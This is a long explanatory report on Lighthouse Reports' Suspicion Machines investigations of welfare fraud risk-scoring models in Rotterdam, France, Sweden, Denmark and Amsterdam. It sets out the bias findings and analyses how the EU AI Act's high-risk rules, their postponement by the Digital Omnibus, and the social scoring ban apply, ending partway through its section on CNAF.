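# Lighthouse Reports' Suspicion Machines and EU law on welfare risk scoring

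## What did Lighthouse Reports find, and how were the findings used in Europe?

Suspicion Machines is a series of investigations into the algorithms that European welfare authorities use to choose which benefit recipients to check for fraud or error. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom based in the Netherlands, started the series in March 2023 with the magazine WIRED and several Dutch partners. Le Monde later joined for France and Svenska Dagbladet for Sweden. The reporters relied mainly on freedom-of-information law, filing more than a hundred requests in eight European countries, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023).

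Two EU laws affect such systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets the conditions under which anyone, including public authorities, may process personal data. Article 22 limits decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, and permits "high-risk" systems that meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules.

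A risk score is a number, often between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a person's benefit file is to involve fraud or error. Flagging means selecting a person for investigation because their score is high. Risk scoring is a form of profiling, which Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as economic situation, health or behaviour. The agencies' data seldom separate fraud from error. In Rotterdam, the label "fraud" covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud.

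### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped build. Officials ranked everyone by score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the first article in the series. The city selected about 1,000 people in an average year, and Lighthouse doesn't explain why this is well below the roughly 3,000 that 10 percent would be.

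Rotterdam's model is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, in this case 500. Each tree sorts a person's record by up to nine questions, such as whether the person is female, and ends in a number. Training builds the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The sum of the trees' numbers, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the risk score. The training data were the files of people the city had already investigated. The model used 315 inputs. Age carried by far the most weight, and others included Dutch language skills, district, the length of the last relationship, the number of emails to the city, and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance.

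Lighthouse Reports obtained the code, the list of variables and eventually the trained model. Rotterdam refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but the charts' source code contained the real records, without names.

The reporters had the model and its data, so they could compare groups in two ways. The simpler way is to check whether equal shares of, for example, women and men score in the top tenth. With d = 1 for a high-risk classification and G for the group, this parity means P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0). A difference may come from something correlated with gender rather than from gender itself. So the reporters also made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, left all other entries unchanged, and scored both. This tests a stricter condition, P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c),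 where C stands for the other characteristics.

In the real data, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. In the second test, when only parenthood changed, the factor for people with one child was 1.09, so much of the gap seems to come from traits that parents tend to share. The gender gap was larger when only gender changed, with women's average score almost 0.02 higher than men's, compared with 0.01 higher in the real data. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Changing the whole set of Dutch proficiency variables from strong to poor made a high-risk score about 2.2 times as likely. Language was the closest proxy for ethnicity among the inputs, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination on the basis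 of origin.

Lighthouse then combined traits into profiles. A "migrant mother" landed in the high-risk group more than five times as often as a single Dutch man. This figure needs more caution than those for single traits, because the reporters built the profiles from characteristics they already knew raised the score, and because changing several entries at once can produce combinations that are rare in real life, such as a sixty-year-old with a small child.

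The training data was also unrepresentative. About half the people in it had broken some rule, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of the city's recipients. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative set of that size would have included about 880, so the model had learned very little about the group it scored highest. The reporters could establish what the model responded to, but they never got the outcomes of the old investigations, so they could not check whether it was wrong more often about women than about men, or whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often.

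Assessments of the model's overall accuracy differ. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve, called the model "essentially random guessing", while Rotterdam's own evaluation put it at 50 percent better than random selection. With a base rate of 21 percent, Rotterdam's figure would mean roughly three hits in ten, which is poor for such an intrusive system but better than chance.

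Rotterdam accepted that the model was biased and said it had changed the variables four times before abandoning it in 2021. But it disputed what happened to people with high scores. Lighthouse says some had their documents checked and others had home visits, and that where an investigator found errors, people had their benefits cut or stopped or were told to repay money. In a letter to the city council, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the mayor and aldermen replied that the model was only used to choose people for a periodic interview with an income adviser. They wrote that fraud investigations start from a concrete tip and have never used an algorithm.

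### France

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), the French family benefits agency, has scored recipients since 2010. Its scores cover more than 13 million households, which include nearly half the population. Le Monde obtained the code of three successive models. CNAF had blacked out most variable names in the current model, so Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine* focuses on the version used from 2014 to 2020.

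That model is a logistic regression, much simpler than Rotterdam's. It has 33 variables, and each possible value of a variable has a fixed weight between −0.81 and +0.89. The program adds the weights into a raw score z, which can range from −12.89 to 9.83, and converts it into a risk score with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A raw score of zero gives a risk score of 0.5. The reporters used 0.6 as an approximate cutoff because 89 percent of the people the model flagged had risk scores of 0.6 or higher.

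High income lowered the score sharply, while low disposable income, disability benefits, divorce and children over 18 raised it. Families with a stable income averaged 0.33, and people who worked while drawing disability benefit averaged 0.66. Some of the score changes look arbitrary. The score rose if a person had last emailed the agency three to four months ago, but fell again if the last email was five months ago. This alone could move someone from 0.52 to above the cutoff, a difference of about a third of a point in the raw score.

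Lighthouse calculated these averages by varying all the other inputs, without knowing how those inputs combine in real households. For example, having a child between 12 and 18 raises the score, but most parents of children that age are over 34, which lowers it. Lighthouse also lacked data on outcomes by group, the same gap as in Rotterdam.

CNAF has a better case on accuracy than Rotterdam had. It trained its models on randomly chosen investigations, and 35 percent of the households flagged since 2019 had to repay something, compared with about 15 percent in random checks from 2016 and 2017. The comparison is loose because the years differ. The serious objection to the French system is about who gets investigated. Investigators may arrive unannounced, count toothbrushes, question neighbours and go through bank records. More than 100,000 people a year face such an investigation, nearly seven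 in ten of them because of a high score. Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* explains that recipients had to file an access request under the GDPR to learn their score. CNAF replied that it sorts files by complexity and has no discriminatory intent. Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that the agency had never audited its models for bias.

### Sweden

In Sweden the reporters had outcomes but no model. Försäkringskassan, the Social Insurance Agency, turned down nearly every request for three years from October 2021, including one for figures that it had printed in its own annual reports. Its supervisory authority, the ISF, had studied one of the models in 2018 and released the data behind that study. They cover 6,129 people who applied for the allowance for parents staying home with a sick child and whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had picked 5,082 of them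 and chance the other 1,047. (Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* speaks of over 6,000 people flagged by the algorithm, which takes in the random cases.)

This is the strongest statistical evidence in the series because the random sample shows how often each group makes mistakes when people aren't selected by a model. Lighthouse Reports ran six fairness tests. The results of three are below, each as a ratio of the first group to the second.

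| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Flagged despite having made no mistake | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | about 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below / above median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The agency could partly defend its model by pointing to the last column, which shows that flags on people with a foreign background were correct more often than flags on people with a Swedish background. When groups make mistakes at different rates, a model generally cannot equalise both kinds of error. This defence does not apply to women, who made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. The model still chose women more often, flagged more of those who had done nothing wrong, and was less often correct when it flagged them.

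The agency did not contest the analysis. Anders Viseth, who oversees its fraud algorithms, argued that being investigated is not a disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. Lighthouse points out that payments stop or arrive late during an investigation. The data cover one benefit in one year, and outsiders cannot tell whether later models do better because the agency has not released its code or newer test results.

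### Denmark

The Danish evidence is thinner because reporters had interviews and heavily redacted documents, but no model to run and no data on outcomes by group. Pulitzer Center's *How Denmark’s Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare* (2023), a republished WIRED article, describes the data mining unit of the Public Benefits Administration, which an April 2015 law made possible. The unit's head, Annika Jacobsen, expanded the agency's access from three state databases to nine. The databases hold information on taxes, homes, cars, relationships, employers, travel and citizenship.

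Several machine learning models use this material. One is used to detect ties to countries outside the EU, based on nationality and whether the recipient or relatives have ever emigrated. A variable called "presumed partner" is used to detect undeclared relationships through shared addresses and children. Jacobsen said that nationality is one of many variables and that the model flags someone because of it only if the person also lives at a suspicious address.

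A flag sends the case to a human investigator. The unit selected nearly 50,000 cases in 2022, and about 4,000 of them, or 8 percent, ended in some form of punishment. It still recovered €23.1 million on a budget of €3.1 million. In Copenhagen, its flags account for only 13 percent of the cases that the city's control team investigates. The team's leader told the reporters that schools and social workers give him better leads.

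### Parliaments, campaigners and funders

Dutch politicians took up Rotterdam's algorithm well before the main Rotterdam stories appeared in March 2023. Questions in the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, drew on a report by the city's own Court of Audit. In December 2021, the Socialist MP Renske Leijten asked about the model again, citing a new article by the radio programme Argos that Lighthouse Reports lists among the co-publications of its Rotterdam investigation. In her reply, the interior minister declined to judge whether the model was lawful and pointed to the draft AI Act, whose advance assessment could help authorities discover breaches before they use a system (Leijten and Bruins Slot, 2022, *het gebruik van algoritmes door decentrale overheden*).

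In a spring 2023 debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023), Leijten described a Rotterdam algorithm that gives a high score to single women on welfare who have a second nationality. She did not name Lighthouse, but complained that parliament keeps learning of such systems from the media. Other members introduced motions asking for a definition of high-risk algorithms and for compulsory registration regardless of what happened to the AI Act.

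Some accounts credit the series with ending Rotterdam's scoring. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, says the city discontinued the algorithm in 2023 after the Lighthouse report. But according to the city's letter, it last used the model in 2021. By then, the Pulitzer Center reports, outside auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city had stopped work on a successor by June 2023, three months after the series was published, and the chapter may be referring to this. The letter mentions Lighthouse only as one of the outsiders with whom the city had been open about the old model.

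A better-documented effect is a set of guidelines that Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, drew up for the responsible use of such models. The guidelines rule out inputs such as city district, number of children and literacy. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2023* (2024) presents them as a sequel to the Lighthouse investigation and adds that the Dutch ministry for digitalisation accepted them. The fund pays for Algorithm Audit's work, so it is reporting on its own grantee.

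In France, the National Assembly deputy Couturier, of La France insoumise, cited analyses by Lighthouse, Le Monde and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net in a written question to the labour minister in March 2024, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*. She noted that single-parent families make up 16 percent of recipients but undergo 36 percent of checks, and asked for reform and compensation. She relied on French anti-discrimination law and did not mention the AI Act. She wrote that more than twenty associations had already called on the agency to stop using such algorithms, and that the politician Stéphane Troussel had used Le Monde's investigation to bring the matter before the Defender of Rights, France's equality and rights ombudsman. The question lapsed in June 2024 when her mandate ended.

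La Quadrature mostly investigated in parallel rather than using the series. Together with the group Changer de Cap, it had persuaded France's commission on access to documents that CNAF should release its older code, and it published its own analysis in November 2023. Amnesty International's documented role was as a contributor. Its staff reviewed the methods of the Rotterdam and Swedish investigations, and one of them criticised the Swedish system in Lighthouse's coverage. Access Info Europe (2024), which campaigns for the right to government documents, gave the series an award and in doing so argued for stronger access laws.

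Some accounts of the findings contain errors. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Social Welfare Funders' Briefing* (2025), which asks foundations to pay for more work of this sort, describes 13 million French households as "flagged as high-risk". CNAF scores that many households but flags only about one in a hundred of them.

### The timetable of the AI Act

Of these documents, the Dutch minister's reply of March 2022 comes closest to the negotiations on the AI Act, since the member states' governments sat in the Council. The minister did not ask for any change to the draft in that reply. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022, Parliament followed in June 2023, and the two reached a deal in December 2023, according to *European approach to AI* (2024). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Argos article of December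 2021 appeared after the proposal and a year before the Council settled its position. The Rotterdam and Danish stories of March 2023 appeared after the Council had settled its position and three months before Parliament did. The French stories came out in the month of the deal, and the Swedish investigation ended after the Act was law.

No known amendment, speech or question shows a member of the European Parliament relying on the series during the 2023 talks. The closest example is a December 2024 question, *Use of artificial intelligence and social scoring by Danish social security authority*, in which Ohisalo and Søvndal (2024) asked the Commission whether the Danish system complied with the Act. They relied on an Amnesty report, which raises the ban on social scoring, and the Act's text was already final by then.

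The arguments about welfare scoring predated this reporting. Human Rights Watch published *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* in November 2021, a month before the Argos article and sixteen months before the stories of March 2023. Its main fraud-scoring example was SyRI, a Dutch risk-scoring programme that a court had stopped in February 2020 because people could not challenge a secret algorithm's scores. Human Rights Watch read the Commission's draft as already classing systems that manage access to benefits as high-risk, but argued that this protected people too little. Most duties fell on the developer, so an agency that bought its scoring tool ready-made would escape them. Developers could certify their own compliance, and people who lost benefits through a software error had no right to complain to the regulator. It was also unclear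 whether the ban on scoring "trustworthiness" covered narrow tools such as SyRI or only a general social score.

The organisation asked for a ban on predicting fraud from records of past behaviour, for a scoring ban that would cover private companies as well as public bodies, and for agencies to publish human rights impact assessments before using a high-risk system. The Act does not ban fraud prediction in those terms. Parliament did extend the social scoring ban to companies, as *MEPs extend ban on social scoring* notes, and the final Act requires some users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The series might plausibly have caused either change, but campaigners had already demanded both in 2021. The European AI & Society Fund, which had every reason to publicise a link to the series, credits the impact assessments to lobbying by its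 grantees and mentions Lighthouse only in connection with the Dutch guidelines.

No change in the Act's text can be traced to Suspicion Machines. The reporting may still have influenced negotiators, and the Rotterdam stories had a wide audience in the months before Parliament settled its position. But the draft Act already covered welfare risk scoring when the stories appeared. The Danish article of March 2023, as republished by the Pulitzer Center, said that systems like Jacobsen's would probably count as high-risk under the draft.

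## Does the AI Act treat welfare fraud scoring as high-risk?

The final Act largely supports that prediction. A fraud-scoring model trained on past cases will probably count as high-risk, whether it scores new applicants or people already on benefits. No authority can enforce the high-risk rules before 2 December 2027, so for now the answer depends on the Act's text and non-binding Commission guidelines.

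Amnesty International's *France* (2024) called for an end to CNAF's scoring and pointed out that the Act treats systems that authorities use to determine access to benefits as high-risk. That describes the category fairly, but CNAF's scoring falls within it only if the formula is an AI system as the Act defines one and choosing whom to check counts as part of deciding who gets benefits.

### What counts as an AI system

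Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system need not keep learning after deployment, though it may. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, excludes software that only executes "rules defined solely by natural persons".

Most of the argument is about the word "infers". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, first published in February 2025, apply the word to how people built a tool as well as how it runs. A system qualifies if its builders used machine learning, or a logic-based method that draws conclusions from knowledge encoded by experts.

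Rotterdam's model easily meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The Commission's guidelines on that definition give a fraud detection system trained on labelled transaction data as an example of machine learning. Rotterdam's decision trees were trained the same way, on the files of people the city had already investigated.

CNAF's logistic regression is harder to classify, because the guidelines exclude systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, described this as excluding logistic regression itself. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) said that regression could fall outside the Act, and that the Commission's choice of examples had no obvious logic.

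The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) took the opposite view in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It noted that the Commission distinguishes adjustments that make a computation run better from adjustments to a system's "decision making models". Only the first kind falls outside the Act, and regression that helps decide who is eligible for benefits is the second kind.

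ICCL has the better argument. The Commission's examples in that passage are weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, where a learned approximation speeds up or replaces an established calculation. CNAF's regression produces the prediction itself rather than approximating another calculation. According to Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a technical note from the French family benefits network, the agency built its newest model from 12,000 randomly checked files. The model looks for overpayments of at least €600 that last at least six months, which 18 percent of those files contained. The model therefore learned from labelled data, and Lighthouse Reports likewise describes logistic regression as a simple machine learning algorithm.

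CNAF could still argue that its system is not AI under the Act. The Commission's guidelines treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only "basic data processing", and CNAF has scored people this way since 2010. ICCL calls that reasoning bizarre, since a method's age has no bearing on whether it infers anything. The guidelines also exclude systems whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" could match. Their examples are trivial, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and a regression with 17 variables does a good deal more, but the wording is loose enough that an agency could try to invoke this exclusion.

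CNAF doesn't seem to consider its scoring AI. Its note describes a governance framework for its data mining models that could eventually also cover projects using AI techniques. The note also explains that the agency chose logistic regression because people can understand it. If the exclusion did apply, an agency could escape the high-risk rules by choosing a more readable model, while still scoring the same people for the same purpose.

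Lighthouse also found cruder tools, including hand-written scorecards and spreadsheets. A spreadsheet is probably outside the Act if it only adds up points that officials chose from experience, such as three for a certain living situation. The guidelines exclude ordinary spreadsheets and fixed rules that people wrote. They do include expert systems, which also encode people's expertise, but a scorecard of this kind does no reasoning beyond addition. Data Protection Report complains that the Commission has made the Act's contradictions about human-written rules worse. The answer changes if someone set the points by fitting them to past fraud cases, because building the scorecard then involved learning from data. Two identical scorecards could therefore have different legal status. The GDPR applies to both whenever they process personal data by computer.

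### Selecting people for checks

Annex III lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk. Point 5(a) covers systems intended for use by public authorities, or on their behalf, to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them.

Fraud detection is not on that list, and the list is exhaustive. An agency can therefore argue that its score only selects people for a check, and that an official then decides eligibility after looking at the facts. Rotterdam and Sweden made similar arguments in their replies to Lighthouse. CNAF calls its model a decision aid, and its ethics committee has seen some evidence that officials don't follow it blindly. According to minutes from Cnaf (2025), 37 percent of the files with scores of 0.9 or more went unchecked for twelve months.

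The European Commission rejected this objection in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. One of the draft's examples is a system that checks benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some for a case handler to assess. The Commission classes it as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal, and is therefore "instrumental" to decisions about the benefit. A second example is a scoring system that helps to evaluate eligibility for social housing or unemployment benefit by predicting fraud or long-term dependency. A third system selects healthcare applications for in-depth examination by an outside body, and is high-risk even if a case handler decides whether to forward them.

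Under the draft, adding an official to the process doesn't change whether a system falls within Annex III, because that depends only on the system's intended purpose. So CNAF's 37 percent figure doesn't affect the Annex III classification, though it may matter under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

The flagging example fits Sweden's model best, since parents there apply for the allowance when a child is ill. Rotterdam and CNAF scored people who were already receiving benefits. The example mentions only applications, but there are good reasons to extend it to current recipients. An authority can reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit only after granting it, so the Act's wording covers them. In paragraph 290 of the draft, the Commission adds that an authority may evaluate eligibility after a "preliminary decision" to grant a benefit, and may find that someone has received too much and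 must repay the excess. CNAF trained its model to find such overpayments. The Commission also counts the level of a benefit as part of eligibility.

An agency could reply that a benefit someone has drawn for three years is no longer preliminary, or that officials, not the score, reclaim the money. The first reply relies on one phrase in a draft. The second repeats the selection objection, and the reasoning about flags applies equally to people already receiving payments. The Commission's flagging example also mentions the "continuation" of benefits. Current recipients are probably covered, but an example in the final guidelines would make this clearer.

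The Commission does not appear to have adopted those final guidelines as of early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. The Commission acknowledges in the draft's general part that even the final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

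### The exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls within Annex III but has little influence on decisions. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. The last option is the most tempting for a welfare agency, which could describe its score as preparation for an investigation.

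The European Commission reads "preparatory" narrowly. Indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions would qualify, but evaluating the individual case would not. Even a preparatory Annex III system loses the exemption if it profiles people in the GDPR's sense. The draft's example of a system that does not profile people is a customs system that assesses a consignment's risk from its routing and contents. CNAF's files describe people, which weakens any argument that it scores files in much the same way. The new model's inputs include whether someone's partner is out of work and whether a child is a student.

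The profiling rule applies only to systems already covered by Annex III, and prevents them from being exempted from high-risk status. If a court decided that selecting people for checks falls outside point 5(a), profiling them would not make the score high-risk.

Annex III's exception for detecting financial fraud applies to point 5(b), which covers credit scores and assessments of whether a person can repay a loan. The Commission's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity papers or income statements in credit applications. Point 5(a) has no such exception, and the draft places creditworthiness checks for public benefits under 5(a). If anything, this weakens the agencies' case, since the legislators considered fraud detection and exempted it only for credit.

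### What the duties would have changed in Rotterdam

A high-risk system is legal if its provider and deployer meet their duties. Accenture had helped develop Rotterdam's model, but the city would probably have been both provider and deployer because it put the model into service for its own use. The table compares the main duties with what went wrong in Rotterdam.

| Duty | What the Act requires | What happened in Rotterdam |
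|---|---|---|
| Data quality (Article 10) | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, with checks for bias | The data included 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880 |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | An "appropriate" level, stated in the instructions for use | Estimates ran from random guessing to 50 percent better than random selection |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Competent staff who can question or disregard the output | Officials referred the top tenth by rank |
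| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Before first use, a public body names the groups at risk and the remedies | The city changed the variables four times and still had a biased model |
| Registration (Article 49) | An entry in an EU database | Reporters had to use freedom-of-information law to learn how the model worked |
| Notice (Article 26(11)) | The deployer tells people that it is using the system on them | People could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them |
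| Explanation (Article 86) | On request, an account of the system's role in a decision with serious effects | People had no such right under the AI Act |

The data rule is the most useful of these. A provider that compared its training set with the city's population would have seen at once that young people were missing. The notice rule would also have made a difference, as would the impact assessment, because the agency must do one even when it buys a ready-made tool. That requirement addresses part of Human Rights Watch's complaint about the original proposal.

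The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups. It doesn't forbid using gender or language skills as inputs, which discrimination law still governs. Providers of welfare systems still assess their own compliance, an arrangement Human Rights Watch objected to in 2021. The EU database will give the public a summary of the impact assessment but not the code or the model, so an investigation like the one in Rotterdam would still depend on freedom-of-information law.

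The right to an explanation may not help people who were wrongly flagged by the model and then cleared by an investigator. It applies when the deployer has taken a decision that has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. Someone whose benefit an official cuts after a flag can use it, but someone who is cleared may have no such decision to ask about. They could argue that an intrusive investigation is serious enough in itself, but nobody has tested that argument yet.

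### Is careful bias testing enough?

In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for picking out welfare applications for closer investigation. This use matches the Commission's flagging example almost exactly. Amsterdam tried to build the kind of system the Act seems meant to encourage. The city left out gender and nationality, used only 15 inputs, chose an explainable type of model, and brought in outside reviewers.

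In early tests, the model still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data until the gap shrank. Amsterdam dropped the model after a 2023 trial on real applications, in which it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

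Some of that reversal may be chance, since a short pilot contains few wrongly flagged people in any one group. But it shows why a test on old cases can't establish whether a model will be biased in use. Reweighting corrects the imbalance that developers measured in past data, and new applicants can differ from the people officials chose to investigate years earlier. Amsterdam's preparation looks close to what Article 10 requires, and the Act might well have allowed the city to launch the model. The city found the problem through its live pilot. The Act does require monitoring after launch, but it doesn't require an agency to show that its model outperforms caseworkers, or to drop a model that doesn't.

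CNAF has similarly removed gender, address and nationality, along with data on how people contact the agency, from the model it introduced in January 2026. Its random sample is a better starting point than Amsterdam's past investigations because it avoids the bias of checking only suspicious files. But the remaining variables can still correlate with those it removed. In CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), members of the ethics committee asked the agency to explain why its results over-represent some groups and to ensure that such correlations cause no indirect discrimination.

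Testing for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects as a special category. A new Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers and deployers use such data to find and correct bias when it is strictly necessary and no other data will do. An agency that buys its model is a deployer, and Article 4a allows it to run the test but does not require it to.

### When the rules apply

Article 4a comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the high-risk rules from their original date of 2 August 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, lists only one relevant standard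 as published.

For Annex III systems, the classification rules and most of the duties in the table now apply from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone the parts of the Act that contain registration and the right to an explanation, but both depend on a system being high-risk, so they probably have no practical effect before then either.

Systems already in use have longer to comply. Under the final text of Article 111(2), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to a system that an authority put into service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. (The Commission's draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus has replaced.)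 A welfare agency that launches a scoring model in 2028 must therefore comply from the first day, while one that launches the same model in November 2027 can wait almost three years unless it significantly changes the design.

CNAF is the best example of what this means in practice, because Rotterdam gave up its model in 2021 and Sweden has since withdrawn its own. CNAF plans to leave its 2026 model unchanged for several years, and it used the previous one for about six. Unless the agency significantly redesigns the model after the cut-off, it can keep scoring more than 13 million households until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The Act leaves unclear whether retraining on newer data would count as a significant change. The delay doesn't cover the practices that Article 5 bans, including social scoring. Those bans have applied to both old and new systems since 2 February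 2025.

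## Does the ban on social scoring cover these systems?

As the European Commission reads it, the ban on social scoring would probably cover a model like Rotterdam's, which used details of people's lives that have no clear connection to benefit fraud. The ban probably doesn't cover CNAF's current model, because the agency relies mostly on information that also determines how much a family receives. Amnesty International and the Danish benefits agency disagree about whether the ban covers Denmark's systems. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of these systems. The Commission's reading, in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is the most detailed one but isn't binding.

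### The conditions

Article 5(1)(c) applies to AI systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time" by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour, or both.

Welfare scores easily meet most of these conditions. The European Commission counts a number from 0 to 1 as a score, and its list of personal characteristics includes family situation, address, income and health. It reads "over a certain period of time" to mean that the data must span a period, as a benefit file kept for months or years does. It is less clear whether Sweden's system meets this condition, because parents there file a claim when a child falls ill and outsiders don't know how much history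 the model used.

Unfavourable treatment doesn't require any particular harm. The Commission gives the example of people "singled out for additional inspections" on suspicion of fraud. That contradicts the Swedish agency's argument that being investigated is not a disadvantage.

An official's involvement doesn't take a system outside the ban either. The score doesn't have to be the only cause of the treatment, as long as it plays a "sufficiently important role" in the decision. An agency could reply that the relevant decision is whether to cut a benefit, which depends on what the investigator finds. But if the inspection itself counts as unfavourable treatment, the decision to inspect is relevant too. High scores lead to most of CNAF's intrusive investigations.

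The agencies' better arguments are that Recital 31 protects lawful evaluations that serve a specific purpose, and that the Commission names fraud detection among the practices the Act does not ban as such. The Commission also wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines. So the outcome mostly depends on where the data came from and whether the treatment is justified.

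### Sorting Rotterdam's data

The European Commission gives an example of a banned system that closely resembles the ones Lighthouse investigated. In the example, a welfare agency estimates the probability of fraud among people who receive household allowances. It uses characteristics with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality, an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work. But the Commission accepts that an agency may assess fraud risk with lawfully collected data that is relevant to allocating the benefit.

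The footnote to this example ends with "Familiales (CNAF)", apparently left over from a longer reference to the French agency. The drafters may have had France in mind, but they did not write that CNAF's system is illegal.

The Act and the guidelines differ slightly on what makes data unrelated. The Act refers to the context in which the data was "originally generated or collected". The Commission also asks whether the data is relevant to the purpose of the score. Under the Act's wording, Rotterdam could argue that its caseworkers collected much of the data while running the welfare system, so even a comment about someone's appearance comes from the right context. The Commission's reading makes it harder to use such a comment, because appearance has no apparent bearing on whether someone reported their income correctly.

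Rotterdam could also have argued that an input is relevant if it helps to predict fraud. The rule would then exclude few inputs, since training tends to favour those that predict something. In another of the Commission's examples, a public labour agency decides who should get employment support, and the Commission treats chronic illness and addiction as unrelated data. Both could easily help to predict how long someone will be out of work, so the example suggests that correlation is not enough to make an input relevant.

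The table sorts some of Rotterdam's data using the Commission's approach. The answers are judgments, because neither the Act nor the guidelines classify these inputs.

| Data | Connection to the benefit | Related? |
|---|---|---|
| Address and household | Who lives together can affect how much someone is owed | Yes |
| District | It follows from the address, but living in a certain area breaks no rule | Probably not |
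| Length of last relationship | A current partner can affect the benefit, but the length of a past relationship doesn't | Probably not |
| Dutch language skills | Useful for helping someone find work | Probably not |
| Number of emails to the city | The contact may be about the benefit, but the number proves little | Doubtful |
| Comments on appearance | Caseworkers wrote them, perhaps to judge readiness for work | Probably not |
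| Playing sports | None | No |

Using some relevant data would not have exempted Rotterdam's model from the ban. The Commission's example of a banned tax system combines income and assets with taxpayers' social habits and internet connections. But the Act doesn't specify how much influence the unrelated data must have. If playing sports never moved anyone into the top tenth of Rotterdam's risk scores, it is hard to argue that this input led to any treatment.

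Language is the stronger basis for applying the ban. Poor Dutch made a high-risk score much more likely, so this data did affect who risked a check. As a proxy for ethnicity, it also resembles the spouse's nationality in the Commission's example. A court that read the Act more narrowly might still accept that the city collected it in the right context. Rotterdam has abandoned the model, so nobody can apply the ban to it now.

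### CNAF's data and its investigations

It is harder to show that CNAF's system meets the unrelated-context condition, even if its regression counts as AI. Income, disability benefits, divorce, a partner's unemployment and a child's student status all describe the household the agency is paying, and many of them help determine how much the household is owed.

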